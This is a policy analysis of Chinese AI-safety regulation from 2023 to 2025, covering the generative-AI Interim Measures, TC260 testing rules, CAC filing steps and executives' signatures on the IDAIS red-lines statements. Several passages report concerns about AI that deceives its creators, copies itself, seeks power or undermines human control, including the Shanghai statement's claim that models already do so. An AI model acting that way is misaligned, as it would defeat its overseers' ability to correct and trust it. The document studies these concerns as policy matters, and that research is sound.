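# Official Chinese signals on AI safety and what company leaders said about risk, 2023–2025

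## What counts as an official signal, and what counts as talk of AI risk

Between 2023 and 2025 the Chinese government and the Chinese Communist Party put out rules, decisions and speeches that touched on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In the same years some heads of Chinese AI companies talked publicly about the risks of the technology they were building. Executives may have felt free to discuss the subject because the leadership had raised it, but a few well-timed quotes could make that explanation seem better supported than it is.

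An official signal is any law, Party decision, leader's speech or state-backed document from which a company can infer what the leadership wants or will tolerate. It is hard to show that a signal prompted a later remark. A founder who warns about AI a month after a Party document is published may be reacting to the document, to a model his engineers have just finished, or to an invitation from abroad.

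What experts and companies say can also shape official signals. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft rule on generative AI that required all training data to be true and accurate. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls this standard effectively impossible. Scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. Similarly, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), concern about extreme risks built up among elite computer scientists before it reached top policy circles.

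### Who sends signals

Ranked by political authority, the main senders are these:

1. The Party leadership. Xi Jinping chairs the Politburo Standing Committee and sets its agenda, as Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. This committee of seven is the inner circle of the Politburo, which has roughly 25 members, and the Central Committee, with several hundred, ranks just below. Their decisions and speeches give direction to the whole state but contain no clause for a company to comply with.
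2. The State Council, the cabinet under the Premier. It issues national plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, and also binding regulations.
3. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has led on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.
4. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which co-signs the CAC's AI rules. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and invites companies to register for its assessments.
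5. TC260, a national standards committee under the CAC. It writes technical standards and guidance, most of it voluntary.

Almost all of China's AI regulation comes from the CAC and the ministries, while the bodies above them supply direction and approval, Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy as of mid-2026. The CAC has more political weight than its place in the list suggests, because it also serves as the office of a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff.

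A text's legal status can be a misleading guide to its practical effect. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, outrank everything the CAC writes, but the AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for developers. *AI Safety in China #23*, from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, treats the clause as mainly a policy signal. A "voluntary" text, meanwhile, can matter a great deal. Developers must register their generative AI services and submit a safety self-assessment, and Ng's *AI Policy in China* points out that these assessments largely follow a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. A company that ignored this document would have a hard time completing the assessment. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding either, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that it could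 preview coming standards and possibly regulations, so companies have good reason to study it.

### How a company reads one

The first thing to consider in an official document is its wording. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts paragraphs from Chinese central directives into five types: prohibiting, ambiguous, flexible, authorizing and pressuring. For example, leaving a matter to "relevant departments" is ambiguous, and demanding that a target be met "by any means necessary" is pressuring. The project's three coders, all domain experts, trained for three months to tell the types apart, and their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. There is no comparable codebook for executives' statements.

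The scheme fits this question only loosely, because it covers orders to officials and the collection stops in March 2023. But it does reveal a gap in the argument that signals "permit" talk of risk. When the Party called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, it was instructing officials to build something, and it neither authorized nor forbade executives to discuss existential risk. Anyone who felt freer to speak afterwards had inferred the permission from the subject's new standing.

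A statement's place in a document is another clue to what officials meant. The 2024 decision has about 50 pages and 300 reform measures, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, and AI safety gets one clause. Because that clause appears alongside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Bureaucrats also treat the order in which agencies sign a document as a partial measure of influence, according to Singer and Sheehan. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, directly after the CAC, so a company could infer that growth now counted alongside control.

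A phrase that reappears in study materials and state newspapers is a stronger official signal than one an official used once at a foreign conference. One such study text is *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问*, a question-and-answer book on the 2024 decision compiled by publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organization departments and excerpted in translation by the Washington think tank CSIS. Omissions are harder to interpret. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that China's arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI-driven cyberattacks. A reader cannot tell whether the drafters disagreed about what they left out or ran out of room.

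Finally, companies watch how the state treats other companies. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the authorities halted Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing firm Didi right after it listed in the United States. In 2025, after the start-up DeepSeek released a model that matched the best American ones, the leadership invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings. Officials in DeepSeek's home province also reportedly began screening its investors.

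Executives have practical reasons to watch official signals. They need the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept their products (it registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before), and many need state money because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025. This dependence does not obviously lead them to say more about AI risk. Singer and Sheehan suspect that firms that once had wide latitude on frontier AI safety may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unspoken norms. According to Sheehan, Chinese business leaders were never as eager or able as American ones to shape public debate, and academics fill much of that role.

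*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, argues that prominent scientists avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway where top leaders have not yet settled on a view. If the same is true of executives, they may have the most room to speak before an official signal arrives, and a signal could reduce that room, which would be a problem for the whole hypothesis.

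### Anquan

The key Chinese term, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". The Party's July 2024 clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, can be translated correctly as either "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" or "Establish an AI security supervision and regulation system." English readers expect the first to mean tests for dangerous behaviour in models and the second to mean defences against hackers.

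Professional translators often have to choose between "security" and "safety". TC260 gave one of its draft standards the official English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation of the same document. According to CSET's translator's note, this is because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. TC260 itself used "Safety" in the English title of its September 2024 Framework.

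Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines safety as protection against broad harm from AI systems, including accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack. In China, security can also mean "content security", or keeping politically unwelcome output away from users. This was the CAC's main concern for most of the past five years.

An executive who says his company takes AI *anquan* seriously could mean any of these things. "Controllable" is similarly ambiguous. Senior leaders spent years calling for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the risk that a machine stops obeying people.

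### Three kinds of risk language

Because the word *anquan* settles so little, remarks have to be sorted by the harm the speaker describes. The examples are invented.

- Compliance language stays within legal duties on content, data, registration and labelling. "Our model has completed its registration, and we filter unlawful content."
- General risk language concerns harm to society short of large-scale catastrophe. "Many translators will lose their jobs, and criminals will use cloned voices to rob the elderly."
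- Catastrophic-risk language covers mass-casualty misuse, human extinction and loss of control (失控), a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. "A machine cleverer than its makers could slip away from us, and we might not get it back."

Misuse counts as a general risk when its scale is small, as with a cloned voice, and as a catastrophic risk when its scale is large, as with help making a pathogen. Talk of AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) counts as risk language only if the speaker mentions a danger. Many founders bring up AGI because they want to sell it. The phrase "safe and controllable" counts as compliance language if the speaker doesn't say what might get out of control.

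Companies use compliance language because the rules require it, so an increase after a new rule is expected and isn't a sign of openness. Catastrophic-risk language is better evidence of openness, because nobody has to use it and the state itself is lukewarm on the subject. Concordia AI reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control, but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

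### The signals, July 2023 to September 2025

| Date | Signal |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
| 29 February 2024 | Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services |
| 15–18 July 2024 | Third Plenum and its decision |
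| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments |
| February 2025 | Launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) |
| February 2025 | Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs |
| March 2025 | Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI |
| July 2025 | Revised AI Safety Commitments |
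| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |

The AI Safety Commitments are hard to classify. They are state-backed, because an industry alliance under CAICT released them, but companies signed them, so they are both a signal and a response. Official signals also continued after the table ends. In 2026, Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time, the CAC flagged loss of control as a risk, and TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered all three as they happened.

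### Four checks

Checking whether a remark came after a signal can rule out a link between them, but it can hardly establish one. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI, signed an international statement on AI "red lines" in March 2024, so the Party decision of that July cannot explain his signature. But there were fourteen signals in 26 months, about one every two months, so nearly any remark closely follows one of them. Someone who picks the signal after seeing the remark will almost always find a match.

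Does the remark echo the signal's wording? Chinese companies certainly do echo. In the last two weeks of August 2021 at least 73 listed firms used Xi's slogan "common prosperity" in statements to shareholders, as Bloomberg's *Chinese firms rush to embrace 'common prosperity' slogan* (2021) reported. Meituan's founder even explained that the company's name means "better together". (Bloomberg had surveyed more than 4,000 filings, so under 2% contained the phrase, and a collection of striking echoes can hide a great deal of silence.)

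*Slogans or Stance?* (Gong and Sun, 2026), a study of speeches by leaders of state-owned companies, provides a useful test for hollow echoes: a paragraph is a slogan if it would read naturally, word for word, in another firm's speech. One annotator coded 170 paragraphs by hand and classed 74 as slogans. Keyword counts did badly at the same job. When the researchers rewrote substantive passages in slogan style, the keyword score went up. Counting how often a founder says *anquan* would err in the same direction. With any method, a closer echo is stronger evidence that the executive had the signal in mind but weaker evidence that he was speaking openly.

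It matters whether a speaker is new to the subject, because an official signal cannot have prompted someone to start talking about AI risk if they already did. Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015, long before any of these documents. Scientists like Huang leave a record of papers and lectures, but company founders often don't, so finding no earlier remarks from a founder is only moderate evidence that there were none.

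International summits, stronger models and commercial interest are the main other explanations for company leaders' talk of AI risk, and they overlap in time with the official signals. Foreign arguments also reach China directly. Discussion threads about the American scenario "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, so a founder who talks about losing control of AI may have picked up the idea there rather than from the Party. Commercial interest can also encourage talk of risk. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University scientist who has long warned about unreliable AI, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. And when Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, and its rival MiniMax prepared to sell shares to the public, they described AI risks in their listing documents,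 where investors expect companies to list whatever could go wrong.

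## The 2023 Interim Measures and safety described as compliance

The Chinese central government's binding rules for generative AI services, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. They govern what a model may produce, what data a company may train it on and what duties the company has to its users. None of the 24 articles mentions weapons or the loss of human control over AI. An executive could discuss these requirements entirely in terms of compliance.

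The CAC released a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May (Sun and Zeng, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*). It approved the final text on 23 May, according to the official order, which lists the heads of seven agencies and is dated 10 July. The text became public on 13 July. A founder who spoke about AI regulation in June 2023 therefore could not have read the final rules, but had very likely read the draft.

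### What the Measures require

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software call the model. Organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development", 2023), pointed out that the exemption greatly lightens the burden on developers at the research stage. It is also a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a model could do damage inside the company that trained it before any customer uses it.

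Most of the duties concern content. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of virtues. They must keep out material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. They must also take steps against discrimination when designing models and choosing training data. The law treats the provider as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes, so Baidu is legally responsible for a sentence its model makes up. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for instance by retraining, and report it to the authorities.

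Training data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and providers need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must label generated images and video under the earlier rules on deepfakes. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file the algorithms with the regulator. That phrase, which the CAC carried over from older internet rules, suggests that officials worried most about a chatbot that changes what millions of people think or leads them to protest.

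### What the CAC gave up between April and July

The draft, published in translation by DigiChina at Stanford University as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), was much harsher than the final Interim Measures.

| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
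| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such clause |
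| Unlawful output | Provider retrains the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider corrects the model, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | No fines beyond those in other laws |

All these changes make compliance cheaper or easier, and the clause on socialist values barely changed. Baidu and other large companies responded to the first official signal on generative AI at least partly by lobbying privately for lighter rules. We can infer little from this about how dangerous they thought the technology was, because a founder could believe that AI might end humanity and still find a three-month retraining deadline unreasonable.

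### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The Measures devote one sentence to assessment and filing. The procedure that grew out of it is much longer, and two accounts describe it from different sides. One is a guide for companies from the Guangzhou city government. The other comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. For a typical public chatbot, the steps are these:

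1. The company files its algorithm on the CAC's website, along with a self-assessment and a description for publication. The CAC created this filing in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, and it is largely a formality.
2. The company asks the provincial CAC office for the form for a second filing, which lawyers call the "large model" filing. The Measures contain no such term.
3. Staff test the model in house and assemble the paperwork: a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
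4. The company gives the provincial office two kinds of test account, one with its additional content-review measures and one without them. Officials can then see what the model produces when less stands between it and the user.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company changes the model or the paperwork and submits again.
6. The province sends the file up to the central CAC, which carries out its own review of the documents and the technology. A company that passes gets a filing number, which it can display on its website. One that does not pass has to go through the filing again.

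A firm that builds its product on another developer's approved model can use a shorter process, called registration, that doesn't require a safety assessment report.

Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan for public chatbots, because officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline. But the lawyers' accounts conflicted on several points, including whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward documents. (In Guangdong they do run tests, if the Guangzhou guide is accurate.)

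No company strictly fails the filing process, because it can adjust its model and try again, possibly for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest can't all be unsuccessful applicants, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. Approvals have since sped up. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies had completed filings for 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year.

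The CAC has not published what it tests for. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to be "front and center", and the technical document that companies work from also suggests this focus.

### The duties as test items

The Measures don't explain how a company can show that its model upholds socialist values. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) turns that duty and the others into items a company can count. It lists 31 risks: eight violations of socialist values, nine forms of discrimination, five commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, seven violations of other people's rights, and two concerning inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

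A company then has to run these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
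| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company checks the model's answers three times, once with human reviewers, once with keywords and once with a classifier (a second model trained to spot bad content), and needs a 90% pass rate each time. A chatbot that refused every political question would fail the requirement in the last row of the table, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update every week.

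When a company does the assessment in house, three people have to sign the report: the legal representative, who acts for the company in law, the manager in charge of the whole assessment, and the manager in charge of its legal part. So senior people at Chinese AI companies regularly sign statements about AI *anquan*, and those statements are about the 31 risks.

### The sentence about deception and weapons

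One passage in TC260-003 goes well beyond content. The general provisions in its fourth chapter instruct providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to "exercise caution toward AI that may have the ability to deceive humans", copy itself or modify itself. Providers should also watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Some of this is catastrophic-risk language, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu are on the list of organisations that drafted the document. But the list has more than 30 names and doesn't indicate who wrote what, so there is little basis for attributing the passage to any of them.

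The sentence also has no test attached to it. A company's assessment has to cover chapters five to eight, and the sentence is in chapter four. The 31 risks don't include deception, self-replication or help with weapons, so a developer could report full compliance without having checked for any of these dangers. Ng also noted the lack of concrete tests but saw a use for the self-assessments. If regulators came to worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, they could ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessment they already have to submit.

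TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), dated 11 October, has no such sentence in its general provisions, so the drafters must have added it between then and the end of February 2024. In those months Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Either may have prompted the addition, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

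The long-term passage disappeared as the TC260 document was being turned into a national standard. In May 2024 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a draft of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). Its overview covers only present-day problems, including cybersecurity and the protection of users' data. CSET's summary describes the draft as mainly a way to stop models from producing content the Party objects to. The two agencies issued the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It keeps the 31 risks, but its requirements omit the long-term passage. By then, DeepSeek and Qihoo, the company behind the 360 security brand, had joined Baidu and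 Alibaba Cloud on the list of drafters.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 discussed loss of control at length, so the deletion doesn't have to mean that officials lost interest. TC260 may have wanted the standard to contain only what a company can measure today. Whatever the reason, the standard that companies use to get a product approved no longer calls for them to consider the risk of a model deceiving people.

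### What company leaders said in 2023

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, gave speeches before and after the Measures were issued in July 2023. If the Measures made risk easier to discuss, his later speeches should include more about it.

On 18 May 2023, Li spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. Ma (2023), in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*, reported him as saying that large models would create jobs and not reduce them. He added that the greatest danger for humanity lay in "stagnation, lack of invention and absence of progress". This is a danger of too little technology, which fits none of the three categories of risk language. His comment on jobs plays down a general risk.

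Five weeks later he sounded different. At a World Internet Conference event in Qufu on 26 June, Li called for comprehensive legal frameworks and ethical standards and said it was important to "prioritize risk prevention" in AI development (China Daily, 2023). He wanted mechanisms that left room for experiments and corrections, to balance innovation with regulation. "Risk prevention" doesn't identify a harm to prevent, and the rest of the passage is about laws and institutions, so his remarks are closest to compliance language. They also sound a lot like the case Baidu was making in private about the April draft.

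By November, three months after the Measures took effect, Li was complaining instead that the industry was putting too much into foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and too little into applications (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). His argument was about wasted money and did not mention risk. It also suited Baidu, which had released its latest model a month earlier and had little to gain from more competitors.

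Li's only call for risk prevention in these speeches came before the final rules, the opposite of the order the hypothesis predicts. The April draft could already count as an official signal, and Li may have been responding to it in June. But his dismissive speech in May also came after the draft, so the same signal would have to explain both speeches. Three speeches by one man are weak evidence, and the differences between them may reflect the occasion more than policy.

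People who had no chatbot to register went further in their remarks. Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of 2023, which Sheehan links to the arrival of ChatGPT. The dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and a former president of Baidu were among those who spoke publicly about their concerns in that period. In June the academy held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Western scientists. All of this happened before the Measures came out, so they cannot have started the discussion. The former Baidu president was the closest to an executive in this group, but he had already left the company, so his remarks are a poor guide to what Li felt free to say.

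On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. In an explanation that Han Kun reproduced in an August 2023 analysis of the filing rules, the operator told developers that the government had been tightening its regulation of deepfake technology and generative AI, and that the apps lacked the licence they needed to operate in China. It advised developers to consult a professional. The operator treated the removal purely as a compliance matter, giving the missing licence as the whole reason and not mentioning any harm the apps might do to users.

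### Did the rules narrow the meaning of safety?

Some of this evidence fits the opposite hypothesis, that binding rules made companies talk about AI safety more narrowly. This could happen because a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to hire people to label data, maintain keyword lists and write thousands of test questions, after which it receives a filing number showing that the state considers its product safe. Its spokespeople can cite that number when asked about safety, but work on deception or self-replication earns no similar credential.

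Enforcement pushes in the same direction by showing companies which kind of failure is likely to get them into trouble. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 AI bulletin.

But the official meaning of safety was no broader before the Measures. Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control until late 2022. Regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes already required security assessments to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading, and the Measures applied the same idea to generative AI.

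The wider discussion of AI risk also did not shrink after July 2023. That October, Yao and Xue Lan, a leading scholar of technology policy, joined foreign scientists on a paper that warned of human extinction, and Sheehan found that the discussion kept gaining ground through 2024. The Measures regulate chatbots' political output and do not stop executives from speculating about the future of AI. If the Measures did narrow what people said about risk, the effect was probably confined to companies with products awaiting approval. Evidence of it would be a founder who talked about losing control of AI before filing a model and only about content filters afterwards. Li doesn't fit that pattern, because he did not talk about losing control in his speeches of May and June 2023, before the Measures were issued.

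## Bletchley, Beijing, Seoul and Paris: statements made for international meetings

Robin Li did not warn of catastrophe in his 2023 speeches. In March 2024, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, joined foreign scientists in signing a statement on red lines that dealt mostly with catastrophic risks.

International meetings are the main alternative to official signals as an explanation for what Chinese executives said about AI risk. The meetings alone may have prompted the statements, because they brought executives together with worried scientists and gave them a text to sign. Or executives may have been able to speak there only because Beijing had already approved of taking part, in which case an official signal still came first, though an earlier one than the Third Plenum decision of July 2024.

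### Xi's initiative and the Bletchley summit

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It is a short list of principles for international governance and sets no requirements for companies. One principle is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". An expert committee of the science ministry had used almost the same words in 2021, as Sheehan points out, but Xi's endorsement of them was new.

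Two weeks later, China signed the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees this order of events as part of a pattern. Before China joins an international effort on AI, it often launches a domestic project with similar aims in the Party's own language, because ideas have more lasting legitimacy in Chinese politics if people can trace them to Chinese roots. If he is right, the initiative helped make signing the declaration politically acceptable in China.

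Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China in the opening session. He presented Xi's initiative, China Daily reported. He also repeated the call for human control and asked for developing countries to have more of a say, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The declaration's 29 signatories, including the United States and the European Union, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but took on no new requirements. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, Sheehan notes, so signing protected China's place in that process whether or not its leaders shared the concern about catastrophic harm.

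The attendance list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, but no Chinese start-ups. Reuters had reported that the two companies would join Wu, the vice minister leading the Chinese delegation. A company takes little political risk by attending with a vice minister, and its presence alone is not evidence that its executives were willing to talk about danger.

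It is also unclear how much Bletchley mattered in China afterwards. Singer writes that China frequently praises it. But when Wu spoke at a high-level forum in Beijing in March 2024, he cited Xi's initiative and a United Nations resolution, and apparently not the declaration from the summit he had attended in Britain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* suggests that this may reflect a general Chinese preference for UN-led forums. Xi's initiative would have given executives better guidance than the declaration.

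### The red lines signed in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings of scientists and governance experts that each end with a joint statement. Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit, with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The participants recommended "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Four prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the statement, but nobody then working at a Chinese AI company did.

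The second meeting was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to host it. The resulting statement has five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself autonomously;
- seek power;
- help anyone to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks;
- deceive its creators.

To enforce these lines, the signatories wanted governments to make developers register training runs above a certain size. They also called for tests that could detect whether a line had been crossed, and for more than a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

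Four of the 24 signatories came from Chinese companies: Zhang Peng; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo. RealAI sells AI security products, so Tian Tian had a commercial reason to sign. The signatures of Zhang and Li are more interesting because, as Concordia AI noted, neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI.

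The statement does not bind Zhipu or ByteDance to any safety measure, as Concordia AI pointed out. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the statement as applying mainly to governments, so a chief executive who signs it, as Zhang did, is mainly asking states to act.

A group statement can also go further than a signer would alone. Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman and a former head of the software company Kingsoft, signed the demand for a third of research money. At a Chinese roundtable later that month, he asked for at least 10 or 15 percent. He was just as blunt about the danger there as in the group statement, saying that AI could lead to the extinction of humanity. Concordia AI's account of the Beijing statement includes no comparable remark from Zhang Peng.

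The statement was also meant for Chinese readers. Its English title is "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence", while the Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which omits the red lines and adds Beijing. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Organisers are likely to describe their own meeting favourably, but they would probably not have published that account if the officials had objected.

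### Venice and Shanghai

The later meetings allow a crude test of the plenum's effect. If the July 2024 decision made company people freer to sign warnings about catastrophe, more of them should have signed afterwards. The lists that IDAIS published give these names:

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (AsiaInfo) |
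| *Third Plenum, July 2024* | |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |

There were four signatures at one meeting before the plenum and three at two meetings after it, so there is no sign of the increase the hypothesis predicts. But the numbers are tiny, the organisers chose whom to invite, and it is easier for a Beijing executive to attend a meeting in Beijing than one in Italy.

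Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the Venice statement seven weeks after the plenum. Zhipu's chief executive had already signed a similar text in March, before the plenum, so the timing of Tang's signature is weak evidence that the official signal influenced him. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua University and may have attended more as a scientist than as a company representative.

The Venice text made larger demands on companies than the Beijing one. Frontier developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", though Futurism found them rather vague about what the risks were and how they would arise.

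Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025, days before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened there. Earlier statements had put the dangers mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and cited examples of models deceiving people. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* interprets this as a heightened sense of urgency. The new wording also fits a rival explanation, that stronger models changed what people in the field were prepared to say.

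Two employees of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the same text, including Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute. By then a founder could see that people from a state body had signed a warning about AI escaping human control. Zhu's signature can't help distinguish official approval from foreign influence, since he had plenty of both.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its statement, as summarised in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The agenda seems to have changed as models' capabilities changed.

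### Seoul and the missing Chinese companies

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies that signed promised to write a safety framework that identified which capabilities in their models would be too dangerous, set thresholds in advance, and planned what to do if a model reached one. Singer lists other promises, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and openness about what models can and cannot do.

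Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Its signature is better evidence than Zhang's in March because the commitments applied to Zhipu's own models, and it also came before the plenum. But the commitments were voluntary, and Zhipu benefited from signing because it put a start-up that few people outside China had heard of on the same list as the leading American laboratories.

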